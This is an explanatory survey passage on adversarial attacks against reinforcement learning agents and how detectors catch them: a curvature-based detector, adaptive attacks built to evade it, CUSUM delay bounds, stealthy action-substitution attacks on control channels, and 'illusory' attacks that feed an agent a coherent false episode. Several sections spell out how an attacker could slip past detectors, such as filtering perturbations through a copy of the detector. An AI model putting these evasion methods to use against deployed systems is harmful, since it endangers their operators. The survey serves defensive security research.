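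K(s) = J(s + n, τ) − J(s, τ)

The odds-ratio test for image classifiers likewise compares a network's scores with and without noise. If the cost were linear around every input, K would average zero for both clean and attacked inputs. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found that the averages differed, which meant the cost was curved, so they designed a second-order test to measure the curvature.

This test computes the gradient of the cost and takes a small step

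η = h · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖₂

where h sets the step size. As in an FGSM attack, the step moves every number in the input in the direction that makes the agent less sure of its action. The test then subtracts the cost that a straight line would predict from the true cost after the step:

L(s) = J(s + η, τ) − [J(s, τ) + ∇J · η]

L is positive if the cost rises faster than the line and negative if it rises more slowly. For a very small step, L is about ½ηᵀHη, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the cost's second derivatives.

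Suppose the cost is 0.13 and the line predicts 0.33 after the step. If the true cost after the step is 0.22, L is −0.11. If it is 0.55, L is 0.22.

A more direct measure would be the smallest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends downward most. But for a typical Atari input of 28,224 numbers, H has about 800 million entries, too many to compute for every frame. Computing L takes only one gradient and two evaluations of the agent's network.

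The detector raises an alarm whenever L is more than t standard deviations above or below its mean in clean play. If clean values followed a bell curve, a t of about 2.6 would give a false positive rate of 1 percent. With a mean of −0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.04, the detector would accept values between about −0.21 and −0.01, so the value of 0.22 would set it off.

### The argument from local minima

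Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen give a theoretical reason to expect less downward curvature at attacked inputs. They assume that the attacker searches near the clean input s₀ for an input that minimises

f(s) = J(s, τ) + D(s)

where τ is now the action the attacker wants and D is a convex measure of the distance from s₀. If the attack succeeds, the agent prefers the attacker's action, so J is the same cost that the detector computes.

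Their Proposition 3.4 concerns a local minimum s* of f, a point where no small move lowers f. Let b be an upper limit on the eigenvalues of D's Hessian, and let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of J's Hessian at s*. The proposition states that μ ≥ −b.

The proof takes one line. At a local minimum, f can't bend downward in any direction. If v is the eigenvector of length 1 that belongs to μ, then

0 ≤ vᵀ∇²f v = vᵀ∇²J v + vᵀ∇²D v ≤ μ + b

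If the cost curved downward along v more sharply than the distance term curves upward, the attacker could lower f further by moving in that direction, and the search would not have ended there.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks violate the assumption, since these attacks often optimise other functions and may stop before reaching a minimum. The proposition also does not limit the curvature at clean inputs. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that the loss can curve strongly downward there, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the inputs. Clean and attacked inputs could therefore differ in curvature, but only experiments can show that they do.

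There is a more serious problem if the agent's network uses rectifiers, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The outputs of such a network are piecewise linear. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved that the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input then has no negative eigenvalues almost anywhere. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, obtained the same result from an explicit formula:

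H = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

where W holds the gradients of the network's outputs and p the resulting probabilities.

For an agent with two actions, for example, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the preferred action's logit minus the other's. Its second derivative with respect to g is p(1 − p), where p is the preferred action's probability, and this is never negative. Within one linear piece of the network, g changes linearly with the input, so the loss never curves downward.

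The detector paper's main text doesn't specify the type of unit its agents use, but it cites the design in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which has rectifiers between all layers. If the agents follow that design, the inequality μ ≥ −b holds for practically every input, clean or attacked, so the proposition can't explain why the detector distinguishes attacked inputs from clean ones.

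Yet in the experiments L was usually negative for clean inputs. In a network of rectifiers, this can happen only if the step crosses from one linear piece into another. In the example, a probability of 0.88 corresponds to a lead of 2. If the lead falls steadily by 1.7 during the step, the loss rises to 0.55. If a rectifier switches partway through and the lead falls by only 0.6, the loss rises to 0.22. The linear approximation gives 0.33 in both cases because the starting loss and gradient are the same, so L is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

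The step length also varies, because the formula divides by the gradient's length. With two actions, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p. If the outputs are equally steep, an agent that is 99.9 percent sure therefore gets a step about 120 times as long as one that is 88 percent sure. Longer steps cross more pieces. Some attacks stop just past the point where the agent changes its action, which leaves it unsure, so the detector may partly be detecting low confidence. Low confidence can't be the whole explanation, because the detector also caught most attacks that copied the outputs of clean inputs.

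### Attacks that ignore the detector

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested six non-adaptive attacks on seven Atari games, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 percent per observation. The second-order test caught 71 to 99 percent of observations perturbed by the Carlini and Wagner attack, and 69 to 94 percent of those perturbed by the elastic-net attack, a variant that favours changing fewer pixels. For each of the other four attacks, including FGSM, it caught at least 86 percent in every game.

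The second-order test did better than both the first-order test and the odds-ratio test in 40 of the 42 combinations of game and attack. The odds-ratio test caught at most 12 percent of observations perturbed by the Carlini and Wagner attack.

These results fit the theory less well than they seem to. The Carlini and Wagner attack minimises a cost plus a distance, as the proposition assumes, but it was among the hardest to detect. The proposition's limit may be looser for this attack, because an attack that puts more weight on distance has a larger b. But the detector worked best on FGSM, catching more than 99 percent of its perturbations, and the proposition does not describe FGSM, which takes a single step and does not minimise a cost plus a distance.

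### Attacks designed to evade it

The first adaptive attack Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested was feature matching, which copies the outputs of a clean input and had already broken the odds-ratio test. They ran it for up to 1,000 PGD iterations, with step sizes from 0.000001 to 0.01. The odds-ratio test caught less than 2 percent of these attacks, while the second-order test caught between 86 and 99 percent.

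The second attack added the detector's statistic to the Carlini and Wagner loss:

minimise c · J(s) + ‖s − s₀‖² + λ · L(s)

In this formula, J is low when the attack succeeds. L depends on the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has no useful derivative, so the attack used a smooth approximation of it when computing its own gradients. A version of the attack that left out the sign did much worse.

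The search covered up to 30,000 iterations, learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and values of λ from 0.001 to 10. It also varied a confidence setting, which controls how strongly the agent has to prefer the wrong action, from 0 to 50. For the first-order test, the attack averaged its loss over 50 random draws of the noise.

Perturbations that were harder to detect also changed the agent's action less often. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen therefore considered only settings that reduced the attack's impact on the agent's performance by at most 10 percent, and chose the one with the lowest detection rate. The table gives the percentage of perturbed observations that raised an alarm.

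| Game | Second-order test, non-adaptive Carlini and Wagner | Second-order test, feature matching | Second-order test, adaptive Carlini and Wagner | First-order test, adaptive Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 91 | 88 | 65 | 35 |
| RoadRunner | 99 | 86 | 85 | 35 |
| Alien | 95 | 90 | 45 | 35 |
| Seaquest | 72 | 96 | 38 | 19 |
| Boxing | 86 | 99 | 71 | 62 |
| Pong | 85 | not reported | 71 | 33 |
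| Robotank | 71 | 90 | 66 | 10 |

Feature matching was a weak attack on this detector. In Seaquest, Boxing and Robotank, the detector caught feature matching more often than it caught the Carlini and Wagner attack that was not designed to evade detection. The modified Carlini and Wagner attack lowered detection in every game.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen conclude, with some justification, that the second-order test "still performs quite well". Even in Seaquest, a perturbed observation was 38 times as likely to raise an alarm as a clean one, whereas the odds-ratio test did no better than chance once attackers adapted to it. But in Seaquest and Alien, most perturbed observations went undetected, even though the attack kept at least 90 percent of its impact. The detector is therefore more useful for recognizing that an attack is under way than for blocking each harmful observation.

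They also see the results as a sign of a fundamental trade-off between misleading the agent and keeping L low, and cite Proposition 3.4 in support. But the proposition assumes an attacker who minimises only cost plus distance and ignores the detector. With λL added to the loss, the same proof gives

μ ≥ −b − λ · vᵀ∇²L v

and the last term can be of any size, so the limit is lost. An attacker also has no need to find a local minimum, because any input within the budget that causes a harmful action without an alarm will do. The diffusion attack of Sun, Liu and colleagues, for instance, has no fixed distance limit at all. The trade-off is thus an observation about the attacks in these experiments, and a better attack might reduce it.

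### How the attack could be stronger

The detector raises an alarm when L is unusually high or unusually low, but the attack pushes L down without limit. In the example, lowering L from 0.22 to −0.05 silences the alarm, and pushing it on to −0.30 sets it off again. Even when L stays within the accepted range, lowering it further gains the attacker nothing and may make the agent harder to mislead. A better penalty would be

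max(0, |L(s) − L̄| − t · σ)

where L̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from clean play. This is zero whenever the detector is silent.

The search over λ would have rejected values that pushed L too low in most observations, but the same λ must work for every observation and at every step of the search for a perturbation. Bryniarski and colleagues avoided this problem in their attacks on image detectors by optimizing against the detector only while it raised an alarm. Nobody seems to have tried this on the second-order test. How much either change would help depends on how often L fell below the accepted range, which the paper does not report.

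The 10 percent rule also excludes attacks that many attackers would find attractive, such as one that lost 15 percent of its impact but halved the detection rate. A curve of detection against lost return would show more of the trade-off than a single point.

The results also do not show how often a single perturbation both misled the agent and escaped detection. In Seaquest, some of the 62 percent of perturbed observations that passed the detector may have left the agent's action unchanged, though the attack still had a large impact, which suggests that many did change it. Bryniarski and colleagues, by contrast, count these joint successes. A score of 94 percent on their measure could mean that 94 percent of attempts fooled the classifier and none raised an alarm, or that all of them fooled it and 6 percent raised one.

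### From single observations to whole episodes

A detection rate of 38 percent per observation can be enough to detect an attack if the attacker has to perturb several observations. If alarms are independent, the chance that five perturbed observations all pass is 0.62⁵, or about 9 percent, so the detector has about a 91 percent chance of raising at least one alarm.

But 1,000 clean observations also produce about ten false alarms. Five perturbed observations among them add about two true alarms, so only about one alarm in six is true. An owner who stopped the agent at the first alarm would usually be responding to a false one.

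Counting alarms helps against attackers who perturb many observations. Under the same assumption, 1,000 observations would produce about ten false alarms, with a standard deviation of about three. An attacker in Seaquest would have to perturb about 25 observations to raise the total by three standard deviations. The strategically timed attack of Lin, Hong and colleagues perturbs about a quarter of the steps, which would produce about 100 alarms.

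An attack that perturbs fewer steps could go undetected. Sun, Zhang and colleagues made agents miss the ball in Pong and Breakout by perturbing two steps. A second version of their attack, which learns when to attack without a hand-written measure of danger, needed fewer than five steps in four simulated robot tasks. These attacks did not have to evade a detector, and their perturbations might be larger than those used to test the detector. Making the agent lose every point in Pong would also require repeating the attack for each ball, which would give the detector many more chances to detect it.

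The owner could wait to respond until two alarms occur within five consecutive observations. If alarms are independent, this rule reduces false alarms from ten per 1,000 observations to about 0.4. In Seaquest, it would still detect 63 percent of attacks on five consecutive observations, but only 14 percent of attacks on two.

However, the detector's results at consecutive steps are probably not independent. An Atari agent's input usually contains the last four frames, so consecutive inputs share three of them. A perturbation that passes at one step may well pass at the next. In the extreme case where five perturbed observations either all pass or all raise an alarm, the chance of detection is 38 percent instead of 91 percent. False alarms may also cluster, for example when the game enters an unusual scene, and the two-alarm rule would then filter out fewer of them.

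An attacker with white-box access to the detector, including its threshold, could also choose which perturbations to use. The second-order test is deterministic, so the attacker can run its own copy on each perturbed observation, deliver the observation if no alarm follows, and otherwise leave it clean. Every perturbation the agent receives would then pass the test, and any remaining alarms would be false, so counting them would be useless.

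In Seaquest, this attacker could still perturb about 62 percent of the observations. In every game except RoadRunner, where the share is 15 percent, it is above the 25 percent that is enough for the strategically timed attack. But that attack chooses its steps by importance, and the observations that pass the detector may not be the important ones. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen do not report how much they overlap. The owner might also notice that L stays near one end of its normal range for many steps, even if it never crosses the threshold.

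Time is another obstacle for the attacker. At the speed that Tekgul and colleagues measured for FGSM in Pong, 30,000 iterations would take 39 seconds for one observation, but the attacker has only about 16 milliseconds. A universal perturbation would avoid the delay, but no one has published results for one against this detector.

### Later work

As of 2026, no outside group appears to have published an attack on the curvature detector. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested its perturbations in Pong and Seaquest, two of the same games, but with two other detectors. One, Layer Regression, relies on differences in how strongly an attack affects the layers of a network.

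Korkmaz used four of the six attacks again in the 2024 follow-up but did not retest the detector. The follow-up's results do suggest that the detector would be difficult to combine with an agent trained to resist perturbations. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the length of the gradient varied much more from one observation to the next for such agents than for ordinary ones. Since that length determines the step in the second-order test, L might also vary more in clean play. The detector would then have to accept a wider range of values, which would make it easier to evade.

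The follow-up also pools gradients over ten episodes and scores how similar their directions are between two sets of episodes, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Pong, two clean sets scored 0.49, while a clean set and one under the Carlini and Wagner attack scored 0.04. In Freeway, the scores were much closer, at 0.99 and 0.95. In some games, pooling gradients might therefore reveal attacks that single observations do not. However, Korkmaz did not turn the score into a detector with a threshold or test it against an attacker who tries to keep it high.

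## Attacks on an agent's actions with a limit on detectability

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen could show only how their curvature detector performed against the attacks they tried. A limit that holds for every possible detector is easier to find if the attacker changes the agent's actions instead of its observations, for example by breaking into the network link between a controller and its motors. The agent then sees the true state but doesn't know which action the environment received.

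A defender with an accurate model of the environment knows how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action the agent chose. The attack leaves evidence only in next states that occur more or less often than the model predicts. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test for deciding which of two known distributions produced some data compares the ratio of their probabilities with a threshold. If this test detects an attack only slowly, no neural network that sees the same data can do better.

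### Adding up evidence over time

The log-likelihood ratio of an outcome x is

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x))

where f₁ is its probability under attack and f₀ its probability without one. Take again the behaviour that goes left half the time normally and 80 percent of the time under attack. Each "left" adds 0.47 to the sum of these ratios, and each "right" subtracts 0.92. The sum rises by 0.19 nats per step on average during an attack and falls by 0.22 otherwise, which are the KL divergences between the two distributions in either order.

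A plain sum works badly if the attack starts late. After 1,000 clean steps it would stand near −220, and an attack would need more than 1,100 steps to bring it back to zero. The CUSUM rule (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, therefore never lets the sum fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold τ. For the sequence left, left, right, left, left, left, W takes the values 0.47, 0.94, 0.02, 0.49, 0.96 and 1.43.

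Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, simulated noisy measurements whose average shifted by a tenth of their standard deviation after 500 samples. The shift is invisible in a plot of the data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 samples later. A threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at sample 112. The 60-sample delay was much shorter than average. A standard approximation for this shift and a threshold of 2 gives an average delay of about 250 samples and a false alarm about every 1,000 samples.

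### The shortest possible delay

CUSUM is almost certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so the theory limits how often false alarms occur and not the probability that one ever does, as *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) explains. Let M be the average time to a false alarm, and I the KL divergence per step of attacked from normal behaviour. In 1971 Gary Lorden proved that, as M grows, the shortest average delay any detector can achieve approaches

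delay ≈ ln M / I

This delay is for the worst case, in which the attack's start time and the data before it are the least favourable to the defender. CUSUM achieves this delay with a threshold of ln M, because W rises by about I per step once the attack begins.

Lorden's result covered independent observations. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews how later work extended it. In 1986, George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent observations at every M. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended the formula to observations that depend on earlier ones, as an agent's states do. His version requires the average log-likelihood ratio to converge to I after the attack starts, regardless of the earlier observations.

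If the owner accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln M is 9.2. An attack that produces 0.01 nats per step then takes about 920 steps to detect, and one that produces 0.001 nats takes about 9,200.

Both figures are too high, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. The second is hardly better than an alarm that goes off at random every 10,000 steps. At 0.01 nats per step, a threshold of 9.2 would cause a false alarm only about once in a million steps. Lowering the threshold to about 4.7 restores the intended rate and cuts the delay to about 370 steps. At 0.001 nats per step, the same correction gives a delay of about 1,700 steps, which is still longer than a 1,000-step walker episode. An attack that leaves a tenth of the evidence per step therefore takes about 4.6 times as long to detect, not ten times. These corrected figures treat W as a continuous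 random walk, which is reasonable when each step adds little evidence.

### Turning the delay into a limit on the attacker

Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, used this formula to design attacks. At each step, the agent observes the state s and chooses an action a. The attacker sees both and sends the environment an action ā, drawn from a distribution φ(ā|s, a). The next state then follows

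P_φ(s′|s, a) = Σ_ā φ(ā|s, a) P(s′|s, ā)

instead of P(s′|s, a). The agent responds to the new state as it always would, so its own choices carry no evidence and cancel out of the likelihood ratio. What remains is

I = average of KL(P_φ(·|s, a) ‖ P(·|s, a))

over the states and actions that occur during the attack. The attacker minimises the agent's return subject to I ≤ δ.

Russo and Proutiere argue that limiting the size of each change, as the perturbation budget ε does, does not make an attack hard to detect, because such a limit ignores how the environment behaves. Noise in the environment may make even a large change to an action undetectable, but with little noise a small change may be obvious.

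The exact problem is hard to solve, because I depends on φ in a complicated way. They therefore replaced it with an upper bound, the average of KL(P(·|s, ā) ‖ P(·|s, a)) over the substitutions the attacker makes. Each combination of state, chosen action and substituted action now has a fixed cost in nats. If ξ(s, a, ā) is the share of (discounted) time spent on a combination, both the return and the detectability are weighted sums of these shares:

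minimise Σ ξ(s, a, ā) r(s, a), subject to Σ ξ(s, a, ā) KL(P(·|s, ā) ‖ P(·|s, a)) ≤ δ

Further linear constraints keep the shares consistent with the agent's policy and the environment. The resulting problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The best attack generally randomizes among actions, because this lets the attacker reach the detectability limit exactly.

The upper bound makes the attacker more cautious than necessary. Suppose a machine jams on 10 percent of steps after the agent's action and on 30 percent after the attacker's. Substituting the attacker's action every time produces a divergence of 0.154 nats per step. Substituting it a tenth of the time raises the jam rate to only 12 percent, which is a true divergence of 0.0021 nats, but the bound is 0.0154. With δ = 0.01, the linear program would allow the substitution 6.5 percent of the time, while the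 true divergence would allow it about 22 percent of the time. The program's attacks stay within the limit, but more harmful attacks that also stay within it may exist.

### What the defender sees

The defender in this model sees the states and the agent's intended actions. The reward is assumed to depend on the intended action, so it carries no information about the substitution. In an appendix, Russo and Proutiere let the reward depend on the action carried out and show it to the defender. This adds a second term to the evidence per step, the KL divergence between the reward distributions of the two actions. If rewards are deterministic, a single reward that doesn't match the intended action can expose the attack.

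A defender who sees only the states has less evidence of an attack than one who also sees the agent's intended actions. If an agent chooses left or right by tossing a coin and an attacker swaps the two, the states look the same as before, but a record of the intended actions would expose the swap immediately. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025) measures how detectable an attack is from the observed states. It proves that in some environments an attacker can lower the average reward without being detected even from an infinite record of states, for instance when two actions move the system in the same way but one earns less. It finds the best such attack with a linear program.

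Attackers also depend on randomness in the environment. If a substituted action can lead to a state that the intended action could never produce, the likelihood ratio is infinite and the first such state reveals the attack. In a noiseless simulator, a defender with a perfect model would notice any substitution that changed the next state.

### An attack on a shop's orders

Russo and Proutiere tested their attack on a standard inventory problem. A shop holds up to 35 items, and the agent decides how many to order each day. Daily demand is random and averages six items. Each order costs 3 plus 2 per item, storage costs 2 per item, and each sale brings in 4.

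An attacker who must stay undetected can only reduce the agent's orders. Random demand hides the missing stock, because three items that never arrived look like three more sales. If the attacker increased an order, the shop could end the day with more items than the agent's own order allowed, which would reveal the attack.

One experiment compared the randomised attack, with δ = 0.21, with an attack that could change each order by at most three items and with a deterministic attack that was penalised for detectability. The settings were chosen so that all three reduced the agent's reward by a similar amount. Averaged over 100 simulations, the randomised attack took roughly three times as long to detect as the one limited to three items.

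The threefold difference fits the delay formula. As long as stock doesn't run out, cutting an order by one item produces about 0.09 nats of evidence, and cutting it by three produces about 0.69. An attacker who always cut three items would produce evidence about 3.3 times as fast as the randomised attack's limit allows.

The attack was harder to detect than the alternatives, but a defender who knew the shop's demand and the attack would still have detected it fairly soon. At 0.21 nats of evidence per day and one false alarm per 10,000 days, the formula gives a delay of about 44 days.

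The CUSUM detector in the test was given the attack's distribution, which a real defender would not have. Russo and Proutiere also ran a generalised likelihood ratio test, which estimates that distribution from recent data. It kept 38 estimates in parallel, based on between 5 and 190 samples each. The randomised attack was again the hardest to detect.

### Stealthy attacks in control theory

Control engineers had studied the same trade-off for systems such as power grids and chemical plants. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defined stealth in a way that doesn't depend on which detector is used. A detector that keeps its miss rate below a fixed level can reduce its false alarm probability as it collects more measurements. An attack stays within the limit δ if no such detector can make that probability shrink faster than e^(−δk), where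 k is the number of measurements.

The attacker replaces a linear system's control signal with Gaussian noise. The defender sees noisy measurements of the system, not its full state, and uses a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that predicts each measurement and uses the prediction error to correct its estimate of the state. The attacker knows the system's equations, the noise levels and the intended control signal, but not the actual noise values.

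Bai and colleagues measured the damage as the increase in the filter's squared error, relative to the normal variance of the prediction error. For a system with one output, they proved that the increase is at most g − 1, where g is the solution, at least 1, of

g = 1 + 2δ + ln g

With δ = 0.01 the increase is at most 0.21, and with δ = 0.001 it is at most 0.065. With δ = 0 it is zero, so under these assumptions a completely undetectable attack does no damage of this kind. The proof also assumes that the system has no "invariant zeros", which would allow some inputs to leave no trace in the output.

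The bound is exact if the system is right invertible, meaning that for every desired output, some input produces it. In that case, the attacker adds random signals that make the filter's prediction errors slightly larger but otherwise normal. The attacker has to know the intended control signal to do this, but knowing the state as well would not increase the damage.

This result is about how accurately the controller estimates the state, not about an agent's return. A deep reinforcement learning agent that reacts sharply to small errors could lose much more return than expected from the filter's error.

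### Damage before the alarm

In Bai and colleagues' bound, reducing δ to a tenth cuts the possible damage per step only to about a third. The detection delay more than triples, so a gentler attack can do more damage in total. Multiplying the added error by the corrected delays gives about 78 units of damage before the average alarm at δ = 0.01 nats and about 110 at 0.001. If the task ends after 1,000 steps, the gentler attack does less damage than the stronger one because it has time for only 65 units.

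Small changes can also accumulate in the environment. Russo and Proutiere's second experiment used a linear system in which a fixed push, measured in standard deviations of the random disturbance, has a detectability of half its square in nats per step. If a deviation shrinks by 1 percent per step under the agent's control, a constant push of 0.14 standard deviations has a detectability of about 0.01 nats per step, but the pushes add up to a shift of 14 of these standard deviations, or twice the normal spread of the state. The alarm comes after about 370 steps on average, when 98 percent of the shift has happened.

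A limit on the average evidence per step doesn't prevent a sudden attack. An average of 0.01 nats permits one step in 1,000 to produce 10 nats. That would set off the alarm at once, but too late if that one action causes a crash.

Detection delay is as important to measure as the detection rate. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports the delay for a recorded attack on a water treatment plant, which lasted more than eight minutes. Its detector, based on KL divergence, raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88.0 and 112.5 seconds for two neural network detectors. How much protection an alarm at 43.5 seconds gives depends on how fast the water can reach a dangerous level.

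### Unknown models and active defenders

The linear program requires the probability of every next state and has one unknown for every combination of state, chosen action and substituted action. The shop has 36 stock levels, and its agent always places the same order at a given level, so the program needs only about 1,300 unknowns. A game played from images has far too many states for this method. For larger problems, Russo and Proutiere suggest training the attacker by reinforcement learning, with a penalty proportional to the log-likelihood ratio, but they tested the theory only on the shop and on a linear system with two state variables. An attacker without a model would also have to estimate that ratio, and errors in the estimate would make the attack more detectable than planned.

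*Learning based attacks in Cyber Physical Systems* (2021) studies an attacker who must first learn a linear system's behaviour by watching it. The controller can vary its control signals to make the attack easier to detect. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) applies a similar idea to tampered sensors. From the inputs that keep the system safe with or without an attack, its controller chooses the one that maximises the KL divergence between normal and attacked measurements. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, instead tune the defender's state estimator to raise the divergence of the least detectable attack that does a given amount of damage. The defender can thus partly control the value of I, whereas Russo and Proutiere's attacker faces an agent with a fixed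 policy.

*Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) extends the attacks to defenders who see only part of the state. It limits how detectable an attack is on average, so any single run may still produce stronger evidence and an earlier alarm. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems, but warns that KL divergence may be a poor measure of stealth over a limited time. Two attacks can produce the same average evidence but differ in how much the evidence varies from run to run, and over a short episode that variation affects how often the defender misses them.

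## Attacks that keep the agent's observations statistically normal

Russo and Proutiere limited the evidence an attacker leaves when changing an agent's actions. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to changes in the agent's observations. The attacker tries to make the whole sequence of observations and actions look as it would without an attack, rather than to keep each change small. No detector that sees only this sequence can recognise the strongest form of the attack, but that form requires complete control of the agent's sensors and an accurate simulator of its environment.

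An older version of this attack replaces a security camera's live feed with recorded footage. Franzmeyer and colleagues also cite the Stuxnet malware, which fed recorded data to an industrial control panel. A recording does not respond to the agent's actions, so an agent that turned left but saw the view continue straight ahead would have evidence of an attack. An illusory attack therefore has to show the agent believable consequences of its own actions.

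### A limit on the whole history

The attacker's problem is to

minimise the agent's return, subject to KL ≤ δ

where KL is the divergence between normal and attacked histories of observations and actions. The paper's own symbol for this limit is ε, which elsewhere usually means the perturbation budget. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

Russo and Proutiere's limit applies to the average evidence per step, so a patient defender eventually detects the attack. A limit on the whole history caps the total evidence in an episode. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event differ by at most √(KL/2). An alarm is such an event, so every detector satisfies

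true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + √(δ/2)

with both rates per episode. If δ is 0.02 and 3 percent of clean episodes raise an alarm, the detector catches at most 13 percent of attacked episodes. If δ is zero, it catches 3 percent, the same as its false positive rate.

### An example with two starting states

The paper illustrates the idea with a one-step task. The environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state has a different right action. The agent's expected return is 1 without an attack. The returns in the example are consistent with a reward of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and 0 for a wrong action.

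An attacker who always swaps the two states reduces the return to 0, but makes the agent observe A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. The divergence is (ln 2)/3, or about 0.23 nats, although the paper reports about 0.11. After 20 episodes, a defender who knew both distributions would typically have odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of an attack.

A perfect attack always reports A as B, but reports B as A only half the time. The agent then observes A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without the attack, so its observations contain no evidence of the attack even after a million episodes. The agent chooses the right action only when the state is B and the attacker reports it truthfully, so the expected return is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/6.

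More generally, an attacker who misreports A with probability a has to misreport B with probability a/2 to keep the frequencies normal. The return is then 1 − 5a/6, so the attacker does best with a = 1. Remaining undetectable reduces the damage this attacker can do by only a sixth. If the attacker accepts a divergence of 0.02 nats, the return falls from 1/6 to about 0.12.

In this example, detectors that check only whether each observation follows plausibly from the last would miss even the full swap, because the only evidence is how often each starting state appears.

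### Simulating a false episode

In a longer task, the perfect attack replaces the first observation with a false one and then simulates the episode from there. At each step, the attacker computes how the false state would have changed after the agent's action and shows the agent the result, so the agent observes a coherent but false episode.

The false starting states must be distributed like normal ones. In the four tasks that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, the starting states are distributed symmetrically around a central point, so the attacker can show the agent the mirror image of the true start. If a pole leans slightly to the left, the agent sees it leaning slightly to the right.

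Consider an agent that has to keep a number x near zero. At each step x becomes 1.1x + u, where u is the agent's push, and the agent always chooses u as −0.5 times the value it observes. Episodes start at 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. Here the true start is 0.1 and the attacker shows −0.1:

| Step | Value the agent sees | Agent's push | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
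| 1 | −0.060 | 0.030 | 0.160 |
| 2 | −0.036 | 0.018 | 0.206 |
| 3 | −0.022 | 0.011 | 0.245 |

The agent appears to be bringing x under control while the true value moves steadily away from zero.

A detector that predicts each observation from the previous one finds nothing wrong. In this system, the gap between an observation and its prediction is

ηₜ − 1.1ηₜ₋₁

where η is the perturbation. The gap is zero if the perturbation grows by 10 percent per step, as it does here, from 0.2 to 0.22 and then 0.242. After 25 steps it is larger than 2, so a perfect attack on an unstable system can't stay within a fixed perturbation budget. If the factor were 0.9 instead of 1.1, the perturbation would have to shrink at every step, and the true value would soon return to zero as well. The attack is therefore most dangerous in tasks such as balancing, where small errors grow.

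Franzmeyer and colleagues proved that some environments allow no perfect attack. For example, if every episode starts in the same state and nothing is random, the only observations that look normal are the true ones.

The perfect attack requires no knowledge of the detector or, after the first step, of the true state. However, the attacker has to know the environment's dynamics and each action the agent takes, and has to overwrite every observation.

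### Learning an illusory attack

If no perfect attack exists, or if it does too little damage, the attacker can train a network by reinforcement learning to produce false observations. The network earns a reward for lowering the agent's return and pays a penalty, weighted by λ, for observations that look abnormal. After each measurement, the attacker updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(D − δ))

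D is the measured abnormality and α is a step size. The weight λ rises when D exceeds the limit, which makes the attack more cautious, and falls when D is below the limit, which makes the attack more harmful. This method, called dual ascent, adjusts the weight automatically, which avoids the trouble attackers of image detectors had in choosing a fixed one.

In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) used a fixed weight and found that any value between 1 and 1,000 gave similar results. Below that range the attacks no longer looked normal, and above it the network left the observations unchanged.

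Measuring D is harder than adjusting λ. The error of a standard method for estimating probability distributions from N samples falls only as N^(−4/(4+d)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and about 38 times as much in 17, the number of values that the simulated walker observes. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore replaced the KL divergence with the squared distance, measured over 50 steps, between each false observation and the one that would follow from the previous false observation and the agent's action under the environment's dynamics.

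The trained attack is therefore limited in how far it departs from the dynamics, not in its KL divergence. If the dynamics included Gaussian noise, the two limits would be equivalent, because the divergence would be proportional to the squared departure. But transitions in the four test environments are deterministic, so even a tiny departure is impossible in clean play and makes the divergence infinite. Pinsker's inequality then no longer limits detection.

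The learned attacks can escape detection because a real detector has an imperfect model of the environment and has to tolerate small errors. To exploit this, the attacker has to match the limit to the detector's sensitivity, which requires either grey-box access to the detector or a chance to test attacks on it.

### Tests on four simulated tasks

The four tasks were CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole; Pendulum, where it holds a pendulum upright; and the running robots Hopper and HalfCheetah. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their attack with the one from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, which trains a network only to lower the agent's return.

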